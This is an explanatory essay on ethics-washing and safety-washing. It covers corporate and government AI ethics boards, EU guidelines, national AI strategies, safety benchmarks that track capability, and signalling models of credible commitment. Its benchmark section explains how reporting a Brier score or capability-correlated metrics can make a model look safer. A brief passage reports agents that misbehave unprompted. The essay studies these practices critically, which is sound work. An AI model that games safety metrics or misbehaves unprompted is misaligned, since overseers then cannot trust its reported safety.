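# Ethics-Washing and Safety-Washing in Government AI Policy

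## What are ethics-washing and safety-washing?

Ethics-washing means presenting ethical principles, codes or advisory boards as a substitute for rules that would change what an organisation does, or as a way to prevent such rules. Safety-washing is the equivalent accusation about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, and critics use the term in two senses. In the cosmetic sense, a company professes concern for AI safety without changing what it builds or how people use it. In the relabelling sense, a company or researcher counts work that mainly makes AI more capable as progress in safety. Critics first made these accusations against technology firms. Some now make them against governments, which fund and buy AI, write laws for it and sign declarations about it. These critics have mostly borrowed the argument used against companies.

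### From whitewash to ethics-washing

Whitewash is a cheap white paint, and by the seventeenth century English speakers also used "whitewashing" to mean hiding faults behind a clean appearance. In 1986, Jay Westerveld adapted the word and coined "greenwashing" for companies' false claims to be environmentally friendly. Other critics have since added "-washing" to "sport", "art", "privacy" and many other words.

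The technology version dates from 2018. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave at a Cambridge conference in May of that year, and supplies the argument behind the word. Ben Wagner observed that policy makers agreed they had to do something about new technology but had little idea what. Ethics looked like the soft option, and it gave some meaning to companies' existing self-regulation schemes. A commitment to ethics could then take the place of a law, and frameworks that offered a way to go beyond the law became an opportunity to ignore it.

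Wagner gives one corporate and one governmental example. A member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The European Commission announced AI ethics guidelines that it would base on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it did not just call for those rights to be implemented. He argues that guidelines turn them into "potential fundamental rights", which nobody can claim and whose violation opens no legal recourse. The Commission hinted at stricter rules later but did not say what would trigger them. Wagner infers that the guidelines would become law only after enough people had publicly broken them, which gave anyone who sincerely wanted the rights protected a reason to violate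 the guidelines. The EU did legislate with its AI Act of 2024, so the guidelines did not permanently replace law, though they may have delayed it.

Wagner worried about "ethics-shopping", where an organisation picks the ethical framework that constrains it least, but he did not conclude that ethics is worthless. He proposed minimum conditions for telling "thick" ethics from "thin". An organisation making ethical commitments should involve the relevant stakeholders early and regularly, submit to independent outside oversight, and explain its decisions. It should also justify a stable list of values, ensure that ethics does not replace human rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Wagner thought that neither DeepMind nor the Commission had met many of these conditions.

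### Google's council

The best-known corporate case is Google's AI ethics council. In 2018, employee protests against a military cloud-computing contract forced Google to back down, and the company then adopted a set of AI principles. *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) reported that Google intended an outside council to help put those principles into practice. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that their agenda covered authoritarian states' use of AI, algorithms that produce unequal outcomes, and whether Google should work on military applications.

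One of the council's eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for her removal over her views on transgender people, LGBTQ people generally and immigrants. They wrote that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power" over the wellbeing of those groups, as quoted in Fortune (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the letter, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google abandoned the council that Thursday, about a week after its launch. In a statement printed by DIGIT, a representative said that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was going back to the drawing board. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had worked on the campaign, praised her colleagues for demanding an ethics centred on justice,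 "not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

Google's eight-person council is an awkward example of ethics-washing. Whittaker objected to who sat on it and what their presence endorsed, while Wagner's concern was that ethics initiatives take the place of laws. It is hard to name a law that the council displaced, and its advice cannot be judged because the council ended before giving any. The episode is better evidence of how little held Google to its own arrangement. The company created the council by announcement, ended it by email, and faced a week of bad headlines.

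In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Ben Green defined ethics-washing as adopting the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. He found that corporate ethics boards across the industry cannot veto projects or require changes in behaviour, and that the principles they apply are too abstract to settle disputed cases. In one of his examples, an outside researcher who had worked with Twitter on a stalled effort against harassment came away with the impression that the company was more concerned with deflecting criticism than with solving the problem.

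### From ethics to safety

The vocabulary has changed since then, at least at OpenAI. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They counted key terms with software and read the passages about ethics by hand. Some form of the word "ethics" occurs in 16 of the 424 web articles. Its use on the site peaked in 2024 at seven occurrences, compared with 687 for "safe" and "safety". OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under the heading "Ethics & Safety", and seven of those used the word ethics. The company's researchers used it more often when writing for academic readers, in 31 of 180 publications, though usually in passing.

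Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they have identified significant ethics-washing, but their word counts do not support this. A company that rarely uses the word "ethics" is not doing much to advertise its ethics, and word frequencies do not show what the company built or declined to build. Their narrower finding, that OpenAI speaks of ethics mostly to academics and of safety to everyone else, is sound and more interesting. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this shift from ethics to safety keeps attention on technical risk and compliance but leaves out questions of justice and of who bears the burdens of AI. If that is right, the accusation of ethics-washing should be reframed as one of safety-washing.

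Deepak P (2024) argued in *AI Safety* that the current enthusiasm for AI safety, which governments and corporations dominate, may normalise exploitative systems by giving them "a veneer of safety". This criticism would apply even if the safety work were competent, because it concerns the exploitation that the work hides. It is also hard to settle with evidence, since anyone who does not already think the system exploitative will see an ordinary product that passed its tests.

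### Measuring the relabelling

The relabelling sense is easier to test, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Safetywashing*. Developers commonly report safety as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Ren and colleagues asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a larger system, see its safety scores rise, and announce progress in safety without having done anything specific to improve it.

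They began with a table. Each row was a language model (26 chat models in the main analysis) and each column a test of general ability, such as school mathematics, commonsense reasoning or broad factual knowledge. After putting every column on the same scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, they applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the single weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. Writing *B* for the table and *PC₁* for that combination of weights, the capability score of model *i* is

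capability score of *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so "general capability" is a fair name for it. They then flipped the scale of each safety benchmark where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between safety scores and capability scores. A value of 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means that the order reverses. As a check, they repeated the calculation with the amount of computation used to train each model.

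Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, which gives a reference point for a high correlation. Researchers often use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to measure honesty, but its scores correlated with capability at 81.2%, so by that standard it was nearly another ability test. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models flattered more. For a test of hazardous biological knowledge it was −87.5%, which is unsurprising because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Overall, around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability.

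Their treatment of calibration shows how the confusion arises. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which one can split into two terms. Let *c* be the model's stated confidence and *a(c)* the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Then

Brier score = E[(*a(c)* − *c*)²] + E[*a(c)*(1 − *a(c)*)]

where E denotes an average over the model's answers and a lower total is better. Only the left-hand term concerns calibration. The right-hand term shrinks as the model gets nearly everything right, whether or not it knows how sure to be. Across chat models the Brier score correlated with plain accuracy at 95.5%. Calibration error alone, in root-mean-square form, correlated at 20.1%. A developer who wants to look safer by training a bigger model need only choose the Brier score.

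Ren and colleagues name three ways relabelling happens: research counts as safety work because a safety team produced it, companies report convenient metrics under pressure from the public or a regulator, and researchers describe their projects in whatever terms grantmakers favour. None of these requires anyone to lie. Warnings from a benchmark's creators do little to prevent relabelling. The social bias benchmark BBQ includes a set of unambiguous questions that its designers meant as a reading-comprehension control. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind, among others, still reported them as a safety result.

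A safety property can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. The objection is to claiming the improvement as safety progress, and to spending effort on problems that scale would have solved. Ren and colleagues also deny that better scores on such tests add up to a safer system, since the same growth in capability raises the risk of misuse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that one may reasonably judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its GPT-2, because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot.

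Later work has complicated this picture more than overturned it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests presented as measuring the same thing agree. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, which suggests that their makers mean different things by "safety". Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests, and BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report for recent commercial releases.

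For AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks, whether safety scores measure something distinct from capability seems to depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the headline measure, above five of the 21 real models with valid results. Scores on a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of +0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only +0.16. The same set of answers can therefore appear to measure capability or something distinct from it, depending on which metric the developer reports.

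Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among seven models, recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Their paper is a preprint covering models from 2024 and 2025, and they ran each model only once per benchmark, but the warning about small samples applies to the whole literature, including the results for the 26 chat models of 2024. For agents, the relation may run the other way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, lists preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave unprompted.

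### Safety tools as arguments about law

A tool can work as advertised and still help its maker get around regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines such tools using a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 when he studied file-sharing networks and copyright. Mechanisms of avoidance reduce the burden of an existing law, by making breaches harder to detect or by moving the activity into a form that the law does not cover. Mechanisms of change influence future law. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying in this second category, and Yew and Judge add that technical safety work can have the same effect.

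Their clearest case of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encrypted data to match online advertisements to purchases in shops. Google could say that neither company saw the other's identifiable customers, and many privacy laws apply only to identifiable data. The privacy technology was real, but it also let Google learn more about what people bought.

An important case is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The leading laboratories publish frameworks promising to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a hazardous level of ability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to trigger these promises, but when faced with possible binding rules, they have described the same science as "nascent". OpenAI did so in a 2023 submission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in 2024 over California's SB 1047, a bill on the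 safety of the largest models, and called the science's immaturity a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which research meant to mature the science, some of it at government safety institutes, makes the voluntary scheme look more respectable, while the science's immaturity remains a reason to delay legislation.

The companies can reasonably reply that a firm can quickly correct its own threshold when a test proves faulty, while a legislature cannot. One may therefore sincerely think the tests are good enough for a company policy but too unsettled for a statute. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools fail or that their makers are insincere, and they do not prove that the companies influenced the law. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act in the name of innovation, and the final text exempts open-source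 systems, with exceptions for high-risk uses, but that exemption may have had other causes. Their argument shows who benefits from the "nascent" label, which justifies examining the label more closely but not rejecting it.

### Ethics bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) argues that criticism of ethics-washing can go too far. She accepts that companies have used "ethics" to push for deregulation and self-regulation. But she objects to what she calls ethics bashing, in which critics treat ethics itself as a public-relations exercise and distrust moral arguments simply because they are moral.

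Dismissing ethics wholesale undermines the charge of ethics-washing, which is itself a moral argument. Anyone who says that Google's council made room for bigotry, or that a company should have protected patients' data, is making an ethical claim. Wagner avoids this objection because he asks for better ethics alongside enforceable rights. Green avoids it too, because he sees the dispute as being over what ethics entails and who gets to define it. The objection applies more to Ren and colleagues. From correlations among existing tests, they conclude that alignment theory, the largely conceptual study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their data show that current benchmarks fail to isolate the problems this theory describes, but not that the problems are unreal. They also allow that such speculation can be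 useful for spotting ways in which AI might fail.

Edward Harcourt notes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that most people now know the term ethics-washing. He warns that criticizing AI can become a way of obscuring our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

### The four parts of the charge

Taken together, these cases yield a charge with four parts, and a critic has to establish each.

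Ethics-washing and safety-washing both require a claim, such as a list of principles, an advisory council, or a benchmark score with "safety" in its name. Such claims usually take little effort or money to make, so game theorists would call many of them cheap talk.

Ethics-washing and safety-washing need an audience that rewards the claim and cannot easily check it. Customers, investors, journalists, legislators and grantmakers can all be that audience. The reward is partly money. Green points out that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both told investors in regulatory filings that products people consider unethical could damage their reputations and finances. Google's council collapsed because one audience, the company's own staff, refused to go along with it.

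The accused must also be avoiding something, whether a statute, a demanding clause in a bill or the expense of changing a product. Otherwise the accusation is only one of vanity. Evidence of avoidance is the weakest part of the case against Google's council and the strongest part of Wagner's case against the Commission.

Finally, there must be a gap between claim and conduct. Showing this gap doesn't require proving bad faith, though critics often assume it does. Yew and Judge distinguish calling an argument a pretext, which is a claim about motive, from calling it washing, which is a claim that the rhetoric exaggerates or conceals what the practice does. A company can do this while believing everything it says. Ren and colleagues could show such a gap from test scores, without evidence of motive. The counts of OpenAI's vocabulary don't establish a gap, because they cover only the company's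 claims.

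## How has the charge been brought against governments?

Critics accused governments of ethics-washing almost as soon as the term appeared. Wagner's 2018 essay used the European Commission as one of its two main examples. The next spring, a member of the Commission's own expert group made a similar accusation, and he could say which passages had been removed and who had wanted them out.

### Red lines in Brussels

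In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and then recommend how the EU should regulate AI and spend its research money. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities. About three weeks before the guidelines appeared, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing in slides for a European Parliament panel as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four members were philosophers.

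In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta reported what Metzinger and other members told them about the drafting. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two ran workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger objects in his slides that in some situations no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

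Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, was responsible for the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. By Klöver and Fanta's count, which included lobby associations, industry held 26 of the 52 seats.

Industry was not behind every deletion. An earlier draft had a section on long-term risks, such as systems that escape human control or develop consciousness. Two academic ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, and it shrank to a footnote. EUobserver later reported that Floridi, like many of the Commission's other advisers, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Those ties are a fair reason to question the advisers' independence as a group, but they do not explain this objection, since many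 members thought such scenarios unrealistic.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, like companies, sometimes put on a theatre of ethics as a substitute for regulation. His newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published with the guidelines, accused the EU of "ethical white-washing". In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he argued that only people can be trustworthy, so a "trustworthy" machine in the hands of an untrustworthy company or government merely makes its misconduct more effective. He concluded that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. He and Metzinger had worked together on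 passages that did not reach the final text.

In the same article, though, Metzinger called the guidelines "the best in the world" on their subject, and he hoped that the next Commission would draw the red lines itself. Klöver and Fanta also found the guidelines remarkably concrete in places, for example in requiring an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops a system. But the guidelines were not legally binding on anyone.

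Unlike the case against Google's council, this one includes some evidence of avoidance. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on ethics therefore displaced work on law for some months, which benefited companies that wanted no new rules. But an overstretched committee with a deadline might have done the same without wanting to help them.

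The language of red lines returned in June 2019, when the group's policy recommendations included a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, thought that this might weaken the accusation of ethics-washing. But they still found it significant that the guidelines had lost that language, and they doubted that the EU would act on the recommendations.

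In February 2020 the Commission took its next step towards legislation by publishing a White Paper on AI. Two months later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and another member, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, ran under the question of whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf. Four years after the White Paper, the AI Act prohibited some kinds of social scoring, one of the practices Metzinger had wanted to rule out, so his accusation now holds only as a complaint about delay.

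### Four forms of the accusation

Critics of governments have since accused them of at least four different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

A government can lend its authority to companies' pledges by vouching for them. The leading example is the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece quoting Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, argued that world leaders had given the meeting legitimacy and so sent AI policy in the wrong direction. The guest list left out groups that AI systems were already harming. The official agenda focused on what the most advanced models might do in future, which in AlgoSoc's view drew attention away from well-documented harms.

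AlgoSoc did not think licensing these models would help, because it feared that certification would let companies shield their products from scrutiny. It cited the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered retests of contaminated peanuts until one came back negative. Nine people died of salmonella poisoning. AlgoSoc preferred system safety, an approach engineers developed for nuclear power and aviation that examines the whole process in which people use a piece of software. It also wanted firm regulatory limits. Its complaint about Bletchley was therefore that governments had endorsed the wrong people's idea of safety, and this complaint would apply even if every company at the summit kept its word.

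Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, a think tank, made the broader case a year later without using the word "washing". Her *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) criticised "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders gather, issue symbolic declarations and settle for voluntary commitments. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen major AI companies signed non-binding commitments that included publishing safety protocols. She feared that companies would pick which guidelines to follow. She also granted that voluntary commitments play a crucial role early in the regulation of a new technology, and she called Bletchley an essential step towards global norms. She wanted summits to lead to binding treaties. Yew and Judge's point about government safety institutes is also a charge against governments.

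A government can also use ethical language to cover its own use of AI. Daly and colleagues surveyed ethics and governance documents from Europe, India, China, the United States and Australia, and found that almost none were legally binding. They worried that such documents were "window dressing" while governments and corporations carried on with unethical uses of AI. They said such uses existed in several of the places with guidelines, but did not match particular uses to particular principles, so the passage is more a warning than a finding. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that businesses, the military and some public administrations tend to "just talk" to keep a good public image and continue as before. He also described an opposite bias, in which people working in ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate how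 far existing rules already reach.

*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) lists China among the states whose AI strategies mention privacy, while Metzinger described China as far ahead in AI-based mass surveillance of its 1.4 billion citizens. These are consistent if the government means privacy from companies and criminals but not from the state. Readers who assume the wider meaning will then think the government has promised to limit its own surveillance when it has not.

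Governments may also use ethics to cover their race with other countries to develop AI. Germany's 2018 AI strategy promised €3 billion in spending, which Daly and colleagues say the government justified almost exclusively by the need to survive international competition, or at least not to fall behind the United States and China. The strategy also promoted a brand, "Artificial Intelligence Made in Germany", for systems that respect data protection and serve the common good. Metzinger explained the European version of this idea to the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost the technological competition in some areas, though nobody wanted to admit it. If people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, he said, trustworthy technology might be the selling point that put Europe ahead again.

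Metzinger nevertheless called the basic European idea exactly right. The competitive motive does not by itself discredit the ethics, because a state that markets its AI as trustworthy has a reason to make it so, at least while buyers can tell the difference. The German government also openly gave competition as its reason for the spending. The accusation that ethics is cover for a race is stronger where rules are missing and outsiders can see little. Csernatoni most fears that the pursuit of technological superiority will overshadow ethics in military AI and mass surveillance.

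Finally, a government can count other work as safety work. AlgoSoc comes closest to this accusation, arguing that Sunak, and to a lesser extent Joe Biden, then the US president, had adopted an agenda whose safety methods have little to do with safety engineering. One such method, training a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the output more acceptable and reliable, but AlgoSoc pointed out that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Software becomes dangerous when it grows so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and much of the harm depends on how people use it. On this view, a government that endorses the companies' methods mistakes product improvements for safety improvements.

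The accusation applies to governments only indirectly, since the companies chose the label and governments adopted it. It also depends on AlgoSoc's claim that the inherent risks of these models are unrelated to their capabilities. Ren and colleagues' result on hazardous biological knowledge is evidence against that claim.

### What national AI strategies contain

Most of these critics base their case on one summit, one country or one set of guidelines. Other researchers have studied large numbers of national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out how they will fund, use and govern the technology. More than 40 states and regional bodies had published one by early 2021.

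Bradley and colleagues, writing for the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital and a Stanford research centre, examined how these strategies treat human rights. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the work. The researchers read every strategy that a government had adopted before 1 March 2021 and that they could obtain in English, covering over 30 states plus the EU and the Nordic-Baltic group. They left out Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia because they had no authoritative translation. They also interviewed seven human rights defenders and specialists in AI governance.

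Most of the strategies mentioned human rights explicitly, but usually in passing. Bradley and colleagues list privacy in 15 strategies and equality or non-discrimination in 14. Only four strategies, those of Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands, dealt with the right to an effective remedy, and for Australia and Malta, Bradley and colleagues drew on a separate ethics document. The low number matters because Wagner objected that ethics guidelines leave people without legal recourse.

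Many strategies promised "ethical" or "human-centric" AI without defining either term. Almost all called for reducing harms but few explained how, though they were often specific about research investment and training talent. Finland's first strategy noted bleak predictions about jobs and, in the next sentence, called them unlikely without giving evidence. Later Finnish reports took the problem more seriously. The main exception was Denmark, whose government tied its ethical principles to actions such as setting up a data ethics council and clarifying who is legally responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

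Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, counted policy measures instead of references to rights. They coded the strategies of 22 countries and the EU by hand and identified 1,829 measures, of which 400 (21.9%) referred to the responsible development of AI. The share was roughly 30% to 40% in countries such as Germany, Lithuania and Denmark, and well below the average in Russia, Hungary and Japan. The strategies contained 816 instruments of direct public investment but only 158 laws or other direct regulations, some of which were immigration rules to attract skilled workers.

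They also separated "rhetorical" treatment of responsibility, which flags an issue for the ordinary political process, from treatment with specific measures attached. Only 89 of the 400 were rhetorical, but some of the specific measures restrain nobody. Using AI to realise a social value counts as responsible, so the category includes a South Korean aim to improve the productivity and safety of the construction industry, and Chinese early-warning programmes for energy use and pollution. These may be excellent projects, but they do not show that a government is willing to limit AI.

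Djeffal and colleagues expected governments that favour regulation to take more responsibility than those that leave AI to the market, but found that the proportion of responsible measures in a strategy had little to do with which approach a government took. They interpret this as a sign that all states promote responsibility, by different means. A sceptic could reply that if responsibility appears in strategies whatever governments plan to do, its presence is weak evidence of their plans.

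In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined how governments wrote their AI strategies. Of the 68 countries and the EU in their sample, 43 had a strategy by October 2022. Only 18 had tried to involve their citizens, and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. Four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) showed how the comments had changed the text. India, Indonesia and Peru asked for comments only on what was in effect the final version.

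Few people responded to consultations in most countries. The UK received 413 survey responses, Norway 51 submissions and Uruguay 28 comments. France was unusual, with 2,407 contributions. Most participants already knew a good deal about AI. Aaronson and Zable could not determine whether the public lacked interest or governments had made too little effort to reach it. They relied mainly on public information, described their sample as unrepresentative, and did not judge how effective each consultation was.

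### What the texts reveal about sincerity

Djeffal and colleagues treat a government's AI strategy partly as a signal of commitment to companies, researchers and citizens. To judge whether the signal is sincere, a reader has to ask what else could have led the government to write the same words.

A contrast within one document is the most useful evidence that text analysis can offer. A strategy that is vague throughout might be vague only because strategies usually are. A government that gives detail on research funding and almost none on rights has shown that it can be specific and has revealed something about its priorities. This does not prove insincerity. A ministry can often promise money on its own authority, whereas a new legal protection needs the agreement of a parliament and several other ministries. Bradley and colleagues also acknowledge that some governments may not have known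 how to apply human rights law to AI.

Counting references to human rights is much less reliable. Bradley and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some European governments don't mention human rights because they take them for granted as the basis of policy. A government with little desire to protect rights may mention them to win legitimacy at home and abroad. Russia's strategy makes the protection of human rights and liberties obligatory, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Russia a score of 20 out of 100, according to Bradley and colleagues. A count would rank Russia above a European state that had left human rights to its constitution.

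Aaronson and Zable come closer to examining what governments do, because a government has to act to hold a consultation and do more to show what it changed. Uruguay showed changes after receiving 28 comments, while the UK received 413 responses but was not among the four governments that showed changes. However, a government can also consult for show, or accept every comment on a strategy it never carries out.

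The EU's record shows that a policy document can suggest much more or much less than policymakers later do. Bradley and colleagues singled out the EU's 2018 Communication on AI as an exception to the general vagueness because it made specific commitments, including one to develop ethics guidelines grounded in human rights. The Commission kept that commitment, but Metzinger called the resulting guidelines whitewash. Readers of the Communication could not have known that the expert group would strike out its red lines, or that six years later the EU would prohibit some social scoring by law.

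## What separates cheap talk from a commitment that binds a state?

Readers of an AI strategy have to decide how far to trust a government that has something to gain. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in arms races, public debt and treaties. Their results can be used to test a government's promises about AI without guessing its motives.

### When cheap talk informs

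Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such statements can still carry information. In their model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not and sends a message that may be true or false. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

Their best-known example puts the fact on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An AI version might run like this. A government has tested a new model and knows how dangerous it is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for extremely dangerous. An ally that cannot run the tests must decide how tightly to restrict the model, and would like the restriction to match the danger exactly. The first government wants the ally to go slightly further than that, perhaps because the ally's companies compete with its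 own. Writing *m* for the true danger, *y* for the restriction and *b* for the conflict of interest,

ally's payoff = −(*y* − *m*)²

testing government's payoff = −(*y* − *m* − *b*)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1. A government that finds a danger of 0.5 wants its ally to act as though it were 0.6. Reporting exact figures cannot achieve this. If the ally believed them, the government would always add 0.1, the ally would learn to subtract it, and the figures would lose their meaning.

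Two rough messages can still be credible. Governments that find a danger below 0.3 report "modest", and those that find more report "serious". The ally responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A government that found exactly 0.3 would like a restriction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Governments below that point do better with "modest" and those above it with "serious", so none gains by lying. The ally's average squared error falls from 0.083, with no information, to 0.031.

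In general, the largest possible number of distinguishable messages is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a conflict of 0.05, the government can send three messages that the ally can tell apart, and with a conflict of 0.01 it can send seven. At 0.25 or above, the ally can't tell any messages apart. At exactly 0.25, a government that had found any danger at all would prefer to send the alarming message, so the ally would learn nothing from it.

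Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree, but it becomes less so as they diverge. Two rival governments that both fear terrorists with biological weapons can learn something from each other's statements on the subject. Their statements about how fast each will let its own laboratories move are harder to believe, because each gains if the other slows down. The model also offers an innocent explanation for some of the vagueness that researchers found in national AI strategies, since listeners may have no reason to believe a more precise statement.

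The model does not show that listeners will learn anything in practice. Even when the conflict of interest is small, it has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose its words with care. No one can look up *b*, the size of that conflict, for a real government.

### Paying for credibility

When talk is not enough, a government can send a costly signal, an act or promise that would be too burdensome for one that did not mean it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend resources upfront that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops.

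In Fearon's model of military crises, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they are penalized only if they retreat. But this also makes war more likely, because retreat now carries a penalty. The model predicts that leaders will not bluff with either kind of signal. Real leaders do seem to bluff, and one plausible reason is that the audience they invoke often fails to punish them.

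*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost.

| Signal | When the maker pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for going back on the commitment | A public policy statement, or a vote in an international body |
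| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | A large investment in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though later conduct can win it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A policy statement binds a government only if somebody will punish it for reversing course, and few voters follow AI policy closely enough to do that. Without such an audience, the statement is cheap talk. A sunk cost can also be ambiguous. A government that buys computers to test AI can also use them to build it, so the spending shows that the government takes AI seriously but not that it takes safety seriously.

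### When a promise holds

A simple inequality from the economics of law enforcement shows what a promise needs once breaking it becomes tempting. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a breach, *L* the loss to the promise-maker if they do, and *G* the gain from the breach. The promise holds if

*p* × *L* > *G*

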